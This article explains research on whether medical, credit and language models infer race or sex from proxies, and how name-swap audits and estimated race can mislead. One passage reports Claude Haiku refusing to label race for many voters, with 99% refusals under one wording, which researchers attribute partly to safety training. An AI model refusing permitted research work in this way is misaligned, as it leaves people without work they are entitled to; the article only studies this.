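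The study also left the image networks unchanged, but developers often adjust a whole network to the diagnostic task, which could make it use race more or less. The comparison with the 20 illnesses uses data from a single hospital, because no other public X-ray collection links images to patients' diagnoses in this way. In a smaller check on Stanford data, limited to demographic attributes, removing race again had almost no effect on diagnostic performance.

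### Similar rankings but different error rates

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in real models similar to the one in the invented bell-curve model. They built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine public image networks with 13 findings. Each model had one cut-off for all patients, chosen to detect 80% of cases in a validation set. They then compared racial groups within each of the two hospitals that record race.

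| Difference between racial groups | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | CheXpert (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |

The groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed cases. Among Boston patients under 40, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for white patients, but the models detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. The chest X-ray model CheXzero showed the same pattern, which arises when one group's scores are lower overall. The models may still rank patients about equally well within each group.

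Lower scores could result from a model's use of race or from any other difference between the groups. Among patients of the same age band, imaged in the same view, scores still differed significantly between the groups for 88 of the 117 models, so age and view don't fully explain the difference, but severity of illness might.

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested networks they had trained on equal numbers of images from each racial category. The median difference in false positive rate was 0.096 for these networks, about the same as for the public ones, and 0.093 for a network with random weights. So the gap can appear even when the image network hasn't learned about race. But Glocker and colleagues showed that even random weights preserve some information about race, so the logistic regression that makes the diagnosis could still be using that information.

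### Why two studies of the same hospital seem to disagree

Kim and colleagues report an average racial gap in AUROC of 0.069 in MIMIC-CXR (confidence interval 0.027 to 0.183). Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant racial difference in AUROC in the same collection, but the two results are more compatible than they look.

Both studies calculate the gap by subtracting the lowest group's AUROC from the highest. This number can't be negative, and chance alone makes it positive. If four groups all have a true AUROC of 0.80, a test might give 0.78, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.83, which is a gap of 0.05. An interval that excludes zero is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Lotfinia and colleagues estimated how large a gap to expect by chance. In MIMIC-CXR, the median gap was 0.060, and chance alone would produce 0.046. A gap had to reach about 0.082 to be significant, even before correction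 for the number of tests. Kim's gap of 0.069 is below that, although the threshold would be different for Kim's patients and labels.

Kim's other figures also suggest that chance plays a large part. Each racial group's AUROC, averaged over findings and networks, was between 0.752 and 0.767. The typical gap between groups was much larger, at 0.069, so different groups must have come out ahead on different findings.

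The studies also differed in how they handled findings that the radiologist's report didn't mention, which is common. Lotfinia and colleagues counted these X-rays as negative for the finding, while Kim and colleagues excluded them. Excluding them avoids some false negatives in the labels but leaves fewer images. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, 97% of the remaining labels were positive, so the AUROC for a small racial group could depend on very few negative images. This makes large gaps between groups more likely to arise by chance.

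Repeated X-rays of the same patient are a third complication, since MIMIC-CXR has almost four per person. Treating them as independent underestimates how large a difference chance can produce. Lotfinia and colleagues resampled whole patients instead, which increased the gap expected by chance by a median factor of 1.18 for AUROC and 2.10 for false positive rates. When they shuffled the race labels at random to check both methods, the difference in false positive rate was "significant" in 52% of tests that treated images as independent, compared with 5% of tests that resampled patients. Repeated images are therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement about AUROC, but they can seriously distort studies of error rates.

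The racial groups' AUROCs may differ, because a test that needs a gap of 0.08 can easily miss a real one of 0.03. In Kim's study, removing race barely changed the measured gap in the six networks, from 0.071 to 0.070, while removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation increased it to 0.079. If most of the gap is due to chance, no correction to the model could have removed it.

### Has anyone shown that a diagnostic model uses race?

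The best evidence that diagnostic models use race is Brown's cardiomegaly experiment, where changing the encoding of race changed the gap in error rates. The best counterevidence is Kim's study, where removing race barely reduced accuracy. Both results can be right. Brown and colleagues trained whole networks for one diagnosis and measured differences in error rates. Kim and colleagues trained only the final layer and averaged accuracy over ten findings, which would dilute an effect limited to one or two of them. Some diagnostic models probably use race for some conditions, and this probably affects where patients fall relative to the cut-off more than it affects overall accuracy.

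None of these studies shows that a particular finished model uses race. To show that, researchers would need to edit the model's activations without retraining its final layer, as the test for use requires. They would also need to check that the edit left signs of disease intact, and compare its effect with that of an equally large edit in a random direction. Researchers have made such edits to language models, where it is easier to change a person's apparent race and nothing else.

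## Do credit models reconstruct sex and race, and does it change who gets credit?

Mortgages offer the best chance to answer this question in the United States, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to record each applicant's race. Researchers can link those records to later repayments and compare models trained with and without race.

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) study how different racial groups fare when lenders replace a simple model of default with a more flexible one. They distinguish two reasons outcomes might change. A flexible model can fit relationships between the permitted inputs and default that a simple model can only approximate. It may also be better at inferring race from those inputs, an effect they call triangulation.

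Suppose the risk of default is higher at both ends of an input's range than in the middle, whatever the applicant's race. A model limited to a straight line will score people at the ends too favourably and people in the middle too harshly. A model that can fit a curve corrects both errors, so a racial group with a larger share of people at the ends will get worse scores on average than it did under the straight line, even though the model hasn't inferred anything about race.

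To illustrate triangulation, suppose instead that the input has no effect on default. Risk is 20% for people with A = 1 and 10% for people with A = 0, and the two groups are equally large. Of the people with A = 1, 40% have a low value of the input, 20% a middle value and 40% a high value. For A = 0, the shares are 10%, 80% and 10%. The input's average is the same in both groups, so a linear model can't separate them and gives everyone a score of 15%. A flexible model can score low and high values differently from middle ones. It gives people with low or high values a score of 18%, because 80% of them have A = 1, and people with middle values a score of 12%.

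### How much of the improvement comes from race?

In slides on their study, Fuster and colleagues (2020) report results for 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They define default as falling at least 90 days behind on payments within three years. The simplest of their three models is a logistic regression on inputs such as income, credit score and loan size. The second splits income, credit score and the ratio of the loan to the property's value into bands, so that risk doesn't have to rise or fall smoothly. The third is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

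They trained the models on 70% of the loans and tested them on the rest. They also used the same inputs to predict whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Default, without race | Default, with race | Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8522 | 0.8526 | 0.7478 |
| Regression with bands | 0.8569 | 0.8573 | 0.7485 |
| Random forest | 0.8634 | 0.8641 | 0.7527 |

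Triangulating race is not the main reason the random forest did better, because giving race to a simpler model produces less than half of the same improvement. Moving from the banded regression without race to the random forest with race raises the AUROC by 0.0072. Race accounts for about 6% of this gain if it is added first, and about 9% if it is added after the switch to the random forest. Race matters more for precision, the share of predicted defaults that happen. It accounts for 8% or 23% of the gain in precision, depending on the order, and 31% in a version that also lets race interact with the other inputs.

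However, the simpler models already predict race almost as well as the random forest. The baseline therefore includes any resulting proxy effect, and the comparison can show only what the random forest adds.

The race predictions give a rough idea of the total. If race shifts the risk of default by a constant amount, deleting race leaves a fraction of that shift as a gap between groups, equal to the share of the variation in race that the inputs explain. Here that share is 6.2% for the banded regression and 8.1% for the random forest. It is low despite an AUROC of 0.75 partly because only about 7% of the borrowers were Black or Hispanic, judging by the reported errors. So if Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted one percentage point more often than others with the same inputs, inferring race would contribute a gap of only 0.06 to 0.08 points. Any larger gap would have to come from differences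 in credit score, income and the other inputs.

This result supports the researchers' conclusion, in their VoxEU summary, that flexibility rather than triangulation is the main source of the unequal effects. But the result is an average, so a random forest could still infer race with high confidence for a small group of borrowers and score them very differently.

### Who would gain from the better model?

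Fuster and colleagues simulated a competitive market in which lenders charge each borrower a rate at which they just break even, and reject borrowers for whom no such rate exists. In the table, the spread is the borrower's interest rate minus the average rate at the time, in percentage points.

| Group | Approved, regression | Approved, random forest | Average spread, regression | Average spread, random forest |
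|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 |

The random forest approves slightly more people in every group, with the largest increase among Black borrowers. But the difference in average interest rates between Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers grows from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points, or from about $210 to $300 a year on a $200,000 loan. Rates also vary more within each group, and this increase is also largest among Black borrowers.

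Part of the wider gap comes from the newly approved borrowers, who pay roughly a point more than average. But the gap also widens among people whom both models approve. In this group, the average spread falls from −0.10 to −0.12 for white and Asian borrowers and rises from −0.04 to −0.03 for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

These are simulated decisions about people who had received mortgages, so they provide little evidence about applicants whom lenders turned down. The simulation also requires an estimate of how a higher rate would affect a borrower's risk, which is hard to make because lenders charge riskier people more. Fuster and colleagues concluded that the raw data overstated this effect by a factor of about 1.7 and corrected for it. I trust the direction of the results more than their exact size.

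The simulation doesn't separate flexibility from triangulation either. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy between the two, but didn't do the same for the change in interest rates. They could do this by averaging race out of each model, as Pope and Sydnor proposed, and rerunning the market simulation. The evidence so far suggests that the choice of model affects who gets a mortgage and at what price, but that inferring race explains little of the difference.

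### Sex in the Taiwanese card data

Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, reached a much more critical conclusion about the Taiwanese credit card data introduced earlier. They trained logistic regressions and XGBoost models, which build decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They tested both model types with three ways of compensating for the small number of defaults, each with and without personal details such as age and marital status, for a total of 12 combinations.

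By standard measures, the models treated men and women almost identically. The disparate impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favourable predictions by the other's, reached 0.99 (1 means equal rates). Differences in the two groups' rates of favourable predictions and errors were often close to zero.

Navya and colleagues then trained separate models to predict sex from the remaining inputs. The best AUROC was 0.65, and models with access to the personal details did better than those with only financial data. Navya and colleagues conclude that credit models learn to discriminate by sex through proxies, and that the fairness measures fail to detect it.

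An AUROC of 0.65 is modest. An input that equalled 1 for 65% of women and 35% of men would have the same AUROC. In the earlier neighbourhood example, that input would preserve (0.65 − 0.35)², or 9%, of the gap between the groups. Even that 9% assumes that sex helps to predict default once the other inputs are known, and the study doesn't report whether it did.

### What SHAP can show

The study's other evidence comes from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs. It starts with the model's average prediction and reveals a person's inputs one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected prediction. The change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Input i gets the average of

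v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

where S is the set of inputs revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only those inputs are known.

Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 20%, and an applicant has a late payment and a low credit limit. The late payment alone raises the prediction to 35%, the low limit alone raises it to 25%, and together they raise it to 50%. The late payment adds 15 points if counted first and 25 if counted second, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, 20 points. The low limit adds 5 or 15, so its value is 10. The two values add up to the 30-point difference between the applicant's prediction and the model's average.

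Navya and colleagues found that the credit limit and the most recent bill had high SHAP values both in models that predict default and in models that predict sex. They take this as a sign that information about sex leaks into credit decisions. But one input can help with two predictions for separate reasons. For example, height helps predict both a person's sex and whether they can reach a high shelf, but a model that predicts reach from height isn't relying on sex. SHAP estimates how much the credit limit contributes to a prediction, but not how much of that contribution works through sex.

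They also compared the SHAP values of men and women. The values for age differed most, with a T-statistic of −6.98, followed by education at 2.40 and marital status at −2.09. They infer that the models rely on different signals for men and women. But a model that applies the same formula to everyone can also produce these differences. In a logistic regression, the SHAP value of age is essentially its weight times the difference between a person's age and the average age, so the values will differ if the women in the data are younger than the men.

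A T-statistic also depends heavily on the number of people. If the researchers calculated theirs on all 30,000 cardholders, 2.09 would mean a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, and 6.98 a difference of only about 0.08.

Navya and colleagues are right that a model can score well on fairness measures and still use sex, as the toy lender with the store cards showed. They found that sex is weakly recoverable from the inputs. Someone could test whether the proxy effect matters by adding sex to the default models and measuring how much the weights on the other inputs change, as Yang and Dobbie did with race in New York.

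### Testing inputs one at a time

Sharma proposes a rule for identifying proxies that a lender may want to remove. The rule is based on an input's most revealing values instead of its average association with a group. Sharma works at Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents covering some of the methods.

Let Z = 1 for members of the group under test. The lender divides the values of an input X into regions, calculates the share of people in each region who belong to the group, and takes the largest share. The input counts as a proxy if

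max P(Z = 1 | X in region) ≥ T

Each value of a category such as occupation can be a region. The lender might divide a number such as income into ten bands with equal numbers of people. Smaller regions can reveal smaller pockets of group members but produce more false alarms. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so Sharma recommends comparing the lower end of a confidence interval with T.

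The threshold depends on the group's share of the population, π, and on the strength of evidence the lender requires, B:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

B is a Bayes factor, which here means how many times more common the region is among group members than among everyone else. Suppose the lender sets B at 19. For a group that makes up half the population, the odds that a random person belongs to it are 1 to 1. Multiplying by B raises them to 19 to 1, so T is 0.95. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, the odds rise from 3 to 97 to 57 to 97, so T is 0.37. If the lender set T at 0.95 for both groups, a region would have to be about 614 times more common among members of the small group than among everyone else before the input counted as a proxy.

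Sharma's test works better for small groups than measures of average association, such as mutual information. In a public US census dataset, a native country of "United States" scored higher on mutual information as a sign of being Asian or Pacific Islander than "China", "India" or "Vietnam" did. Sharma's test flagged those three countries but not the United States.

The formula doesn't specify what B should be. Sharma suggests looking at the values of B for inputs that experts have already reviewed and accepted, such as credit scores. This would make the rule consistent with current practice, but if credit scores carry strong evidence of race, a lender would also accept other inputs with equally strong evidence.

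### Why combinations escape the test

For each of the ten weak inputs in the earlier example, a value of 1 is only 1.5 times as common among people with A = 1, far below a threshold of 19. But a combination of nine ones and one zero is 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as common among them. A model with all ten inputs could therefore infer the group of an applicant with that combination more confidently than the lender's rule allows, even though each input passes on its own.

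Checking every combination of hundreds of inputs isn't feasible, and most combinations would describe too few people to give reliable estimates. Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only single inputs and recommends measuring disparate impact to guard against proxies formed by combinations. That would reveal a gap between groups, but not whether such a proxy had caused it.

The same problem affects Sharma's alternative to deleting a proxy. A lender could, for example, cap the length of credit history so that very long histories no longer identify older applicants. Sharma generalises this with a feature adjuster, a model g that adds a correction to the proxy:

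adjusted proxy = original proxy + g(other inputs)

Training optimizes g to reduce the largest group share in any region while keeping the corrections small. Training requires records of group membership, but using the finished adjuster does not.

Sharma tried this on California census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. People who chose "some other race alone" made up 11.7% of the data but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. This made education a proxy at B = 3, which Sharma chose for illustration. At B = 19, the threshold would be 0.72 and education would easily pass. Removing education lowered the model's AUROC by 0.010. One version of the adjuster reduced the largest group share to 16% while keeping 77% of the accuracy that education had contributed.

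But the final model receives both the adjusted proxy and the other inputs that g used to calculate the correction. Suppose g adds five years to the credit history of everyone in a certain occupation. A model that has the adjusted history and the occupation can subtract the five years. A sufficiently flexible model could undo any g this way and recover the original proxy exactly, so the adjusted inputs together contain as much information about the group as before. The adjuster may still make that information harder for a particular model to use, but passing the one-input test doesn't show that it does.

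### How lenders audit without recorded race

Lenders also audit their approvals. According to Sharma, they typically compare approval rates between groups, then search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the business equally well with a smaller gap. This search reflects how a US disparate-impact claim works. Laufer and colleagues explain that a rejected applicant first shows that approval rates differ between groups. The lender can reply that its model is necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as predicting default. The applicant can still win by producing an equally effective model with a smaller gap.

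Such models often exist, because many models can be equally accurate overall while approving different people. Proving that one is equally accurate is harder, since a lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them loans. Laufer and colleagues also prove that, if no two applicants are identical, there is always a rule with perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity on another, for example one that memorises the first dataset and approves everyone in the second. They conclude that courts should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on new applicants.

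Regulation B no longer allows these claims, but Laufer and colleagues, who wrote before that change, list the Fair Housing Act as a separate basis for them.

Comparing approval rates requires knowing each applicant's race, which lenders outside the mortgage market seldom do. Many estimate it from surname and address with BISG. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give its formula for the probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to racial group r:

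P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum covers all groups. The first term usually comes from census tables of surnames, and the second is the share of group r's whole population that lives in the area.

In a simplified case with two groups, 70% of the people with an applicant's surname are white and 30% are Black. The applicant's area is home to 0.01% of all white people and 0.05% of all Black people. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.7 × 0.01% = 0.007% for white and 0.3 × 0.05% = 0.015% for Black, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.015/(0.007 + 0.015), or 68%.

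BISG assumes that people of the same race with different surnames are equally likely to live in any given area. This is often untrue, for example when relatives who share a surname live near one another. A newer version also uses first names and makes a similar assumption.

US regulators used estimated race in a series of car-loan cases, starting with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether the estimates were reliable enough for cases with large legal and financial consequences.

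### How errors in estimated race distort an audit

Xin and colleagues tested the version with first names on about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, who had reported their own race when they registered. They labelled each voter with the most probable race. Of the people labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black and 22% as white. Of the voters who described themselves as Black, the method labelled only 65% as Black and 32% as white.

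The researchers combined these records with car insurance premiums because the voter file has no loan data. They assigned each voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Voters who reported their race as Black had premiums that were $2.66 a month higher, on average, than those who reported their race as white.

Mislabelling puts many white voters in the group labelled Black and many Black voters in the group labelled white. If every person paid the average premium of their self-reported group, those labelled Black would pay on average $2.08 more than self-reported white people, and those labelled white would pay $0.37 more. An audit would then find a difference of $1.71, about a third less than the true difference.

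When Xin and colleagues used the real premiums with the estimated labels, however, the difference was $3.42, 29% too large. The errors depend on where people live. A white person in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labeled Black, and premiums also tend to be higher in such areas. The estimate was still too large, $2.27 instead of $1.74, after the researchers controlled for age, sex and the income, poverty and unemployment of the ZIP code. For Hispanic voters, the estimate without these controls was too small, $3.32 instead of $3.55.

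These premiums vary only with ZIP code, age and sex, so errors related to location probably matter more for them than for loans. But Xin and colleagues cite mortgage studies in which BISG exaggerated racial differences and other lending studies in which estimated race understated them. A lender therefore can't assume it knows whether its audit overstates or understates these differences.

Using estimated race to correct a model is no safer. Generali Lince and colleagues report that this generally fails to equalise predictions between the true groups. Suppose a lender estimates each applicant's group, A, from their neighbourhood, with 100 applicants in each estimated group. The first contains 80 people with A = 1 and 20 with A = 0, and the second contains 20 with A = 1 and 80 with A = 0. The lender approves 60 people from each, so an audit by estimated group finds no difference. But it chooses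 those with the most savings, and people with A = 0 have more. In the first group it approves all 20 people with A = 0 and 40 with A = 1, and in the second it approves 60 people with A = 0. Overall, it approves 80% of the people with A = 0 and 40% of those with A = 1, so equality by estimated group doesn't guarantee equality by true group.

Estimated labels weaken Sharma's proxy test too. If the estimates average 0.9 for group members and 0.1 for everyone else, a region that is really 95% group members will appear to be 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. This correction fails if the input being tested was also used to make the estimates, and BISG uses ZIP code, perhaps the most suspicious input in lending.

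### When the application is text

A language model can judge the written parts of a loan application, where dialect and word choice could be proxies. Sharma cites an argument by Anthis and colleagues that general-purpose language models can't satisfy fairness through unawareness, partly because they can infer group membership from what people write.

Sharma suggests screening the text before it reaches the language model. A classifier would estimate the probability that the writer belongs to a protected group, and another system would rewrite revealing passages, perhaps by removing references to the group or changing dialect into standard English. Sharma hasn't tested this, and warns that researchers have not extensively evaluated whether such rewriting preserves meaning. The classifier would measure only whether the text reveals the attribute. To learn whether that affects the decision,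 a lender would still need to change the revealing wording, keep the applicant's finances the same, and compare the decisions.

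## Do names change language models' decisions about people?

Economists have tested employers for discrimination for decades by changing only the name on a job application. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, using names common among either white or Black Americans. Résumés with the white names got 50% more callbacks, a difference of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compares language models with the employers in both experiments.

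A paired audit of a language model works the same way. A researcher makes two copies of an application that differ only in the name, gives each copy to the model with the same instructions, and compares the answers. The average difference over many applications and names is the effect of the name. A model is easier to test than an employer because the researcher can run each copy separately, so the first doesn't affect the answer to the second.

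### What a change of name measures

Since nothing else in the application changes, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the name. But names suggest class, age and national origin as well as race, so a model that marks down an applicant called DaQuan may be responding to his apparent race, to an assumption about his family's income, or to both. The lender had the same problem with ZIP code, which also carried two kinds of information.

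Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) accept in *What's in a Name?* that their audit identifies the effect of names, not of race. They therefore see their results as possible evidence of disparate impact but not of disparate treatment. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé screening, likewise uses labels such as "Black female" only as shorthand for the signal in a name.

Using many names for each group helps because the quirks of single names tend to average out. But Salinas and colleagues gave all their Black first names the surname Washington and all their white ones the surname Becker. If a model responded to something other than race in those two surnames, it would show up in the audit as an effect of race.

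### How well do language models read names?

A model can infer race from a name only if it associates names with race. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested several models on voter records from Florida and North Carolina, where people report their own race when they register. The prompt gave each voter's name and county and asked for a racial category. Each state's sample contained 2,500 voters from each of four groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian), so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

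The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 83.8% of the Florida voters correctly, compared with 68.2% for BISG. The difference was especially large for Black voters, of whom Gemini identified 81.7% and BISG 48.8%. First names probably explain much of the difference, since this version of BISG ignores them. Without first names, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 69.9%, close to BISG's.

Dasanaike's abstract gives a slightly higher figure, 84.7%, and compares it with BISG's 68.2%. But the 84.7% comes from a sample of 300 voters, on which BISG scored 79.8%. The effect of reasoning was also tested on samples of 300. Letting models reason at length before answering raised accuracy in Florida by 1.0 to 3.4 points, or three to ten voters. In North Carolina, two of the three models did slightly worse with reasoning, so it isn't clear that reasoning helps.

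Some models often decline to answer. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked three models to classify North Carolina voters and scored the models on the 17,998 voters who had reported one of the same four categories. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label for only 50.5% of them, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 90.7%, and 78.6% of its labels were correct.

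Haiku's high accuracy came largely from skipping hard names. Pyethnicity, a small classifier trained on voter files, was right for 90.0% of the voters that both it and Haiku could label. When Pipal and colleagues kept only the most confident half of pyethnicity's labels, its accuracy rose to 94.1%. Haiku also left 75% of the Black voters unlabelled, but only 18% of the Hispanic voters.

Uncertainty doesn't explain all of Haiku's missing answers. Adding the voter's county makes race easier to infer, yet it reduced the share of voters Haiku labelled from about 54% to 31%. One wording of the request led to refusals for 99% of names. Pipal and colleagues attribute refusals partly to safety training. A model's refusal to state someone's race is therefore weak evidence that the model can't infer it.

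A correct answer shows that the model can recover race from the name, but it may not do so when judging a résumé. Audits also use unusually distinctive names. In Pipal's data, a version of BISG that used only surnames labelled 82% of the Black voters as white. If a name like Lakisha Washington changes a model's decision, the names of most Black applicants would probably have a smaller effect.

### Audits that favour different groups

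Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. Some prompts stated the person's age, race and gender, while others gave an age and a name. They compared the probability the model assigned to "yes", which was always the better outcome for the person.

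When the prompt stated race and gender, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white. The effect was much smaller when names implied race and gender instead, and for Black names it wasn't statistically significant. Names may have had less effect because they are uncertain signs of race, or because the model responded to the explicit mention of race. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that discrimination is illegal removed most of the difference.

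Salinas and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction when they asked GPT-4 for advice about named people. They ran each combination of 42 prompts and 40 names 100 times. In one prompt, a buyer asked what to offer for a bicycle. GPT-4 suggested an average of $154 if the seller had a white name and $74 if the seller had a Black name. By race and gender, the averages ranged from $226 for white men's names to $61 for Black women's names.

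The gap almost disappeared when the prompt included the bicycle's make, model and year ($342 and $338), and disappeared completely when it also included an estimated value of $500 ($394 for both). But for a house, adding a description created a gap. GPT-4 suggested similar amounts for white and Black sellers without the description, but about $303,000 for white sellers and $276,000 for Black sellers with it. Some answers explicitly assumed that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood, so the name had apparently changed the model's guess about the house as well as the seller.

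*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and other models on résumés. According to its 2024 preprint, the team created about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs from the characteristics of real applicants, then gave each one a name at random, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The team's summary for VoxDev, *AI in hiring*, reports that the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with the same qualifications. An audit that averaged over men and women could easily miss this pattern.

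Other résumé studies differ on which race and sex models favour. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and candidates who weren't white. In a study described in University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), three models ranked résumés. According to HR Dive, those models favoured white names 85% of the time and women's names 11% of the time. These percentages measure how often a group came out ahead, not by how much.

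### Gaps and reversals in 14 models

Gao and colleagues repeated the employers' test on 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. The researchers compared 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a white name. The table shows, for five of the models, how often only one candidate in a pair got a yes.

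| Model | Only the white-named candidate | Only the Black-named candidate | Gap in callback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points, favouring white names |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 points, favouring Black names |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.16 points, not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.14 points, not significant |
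| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 0.67 points, favouring Black names |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white names. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and the other four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

The average gap doesn't show how often a name changed a decision. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, about 12%, but these differences almost cancelled out in the average. Gemma-4-31B did so in only about 2% of pairs but had a larger average gap, because its differences mostly went in one direction.

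Many of these reversals may have nothing to do with race. If a candidate is close to the model's threshold, swapping one white name for another might also change the answer. A researcher could check this by comparing pairs of names from the same group. If the model's answers changed just as often between those names, the model would be inconsistent but not consistently biased, although a rejected candidate would still have lost an interview because of their name.

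### Why the favoured group changes

Gao and colleagues attribute the shift towards Black names to post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Gaebler and colleagues suspect the same cause. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that training examples meant to counter racism may have made Claude 2.0 too favourable to some groups, or that the people who rated its answers had different preferences from the general public. None of these studies tested these explanations by changing the training.

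A model's age can't be the whole explanation. Gao's only model from 2023 favoured white names, but Claude 2.0, released the same year, favoured minorities. In Salinas's study, GPT-4o, which came later, gave worse advice about people with Black names.

A name's influence also depends on what else is in the prompt. If someone asks what to offer for a bicycle and gives only the seller's name, the model has little else to base a price on. A résumé contains evidence about the candidate, so the name should have less influence. This could explain why Salinas and colleagues found that one price was double another, while most hiring audits find much smaller differences.

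The form of the question can also matter. In a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B tended to choose women when selecting from a group of candidates, but assigned them lower salaries when considering candidates individually. To test this effect systematically, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, with matching requests under white, Black, Hispanic and Asian names.

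When the models scored each request separately from 1 to 5, requests with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with white names, Hispanic names 0.06 higher and Asian names 0.05 higher. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian names ranked 0.067 places below white names, Black names ranked no differently from white names, and the result for Hispanic names was uncertain. The effect for Asian names therefore reversed with the form of the question, but it was tiny in both cases.

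Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among the people making requests. When the requests were identical except for the names, most models almost always gave everyone the same amount. When the people also had different stories, which made the comparison of names less obvious, the average gap between white people and other groups rose from $36 to $121. The stories had a larger effect than the names. People whose problems had an outside cause, such as being laid off, received $469 more than people whose problems came from their own choices.

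Lukk suggests that models may recognise the obvious prompts as bias tests and answer more carefully, but also notes that dividing the money equally is the right answer when the requests are identical. Chance may explain part of the increase to $121. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction, so random gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. Chance is also more likely to create such gaps when the stories differ than when everyone gets the same amount.

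Even the order of the names can have a large effect. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked models which of two first names better completed sentences such as one about a person's 45th birthday. Depending on the model, the name listed first was about 2.5 to 22 times as likely to be chosen as the name listed second. Sex, age and popularity had smaller effects, and race had the smallest. The methods section lists five models, all small and fairly old, though the abstract gives the number as six.

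The study concludes that all the models leaned towards white names, but in its results two of the five leaned slightly the other way. Some of the age preference may be sensible, since a name popular in the 1980s fits a 45th birthday better than one popular in the 2010s. The study shows that models associate names with situations, but it doesn't test decisions about people with known qualifications.

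### Testing the audits themselves

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 12 fictitious profiles from each field and gave every profile 40 names, five for each combination of sex and race (again white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). Five models answered 40,726 requests in total: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and the open-weight models Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3.

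The models scored single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, or ranked four applications together, with ties allowed. In some rankings, the four applications were identical except for the names. In others, they differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position.

Vohra and Ravikiran's main test, chosen before they collected the data, was whether the gap between Black and white names in hiring changed between scores and rankings. They estimated the change at 0.01 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They also made 36 planned comparisons, covering three racial groups and women across three fields and three forms of question. None was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

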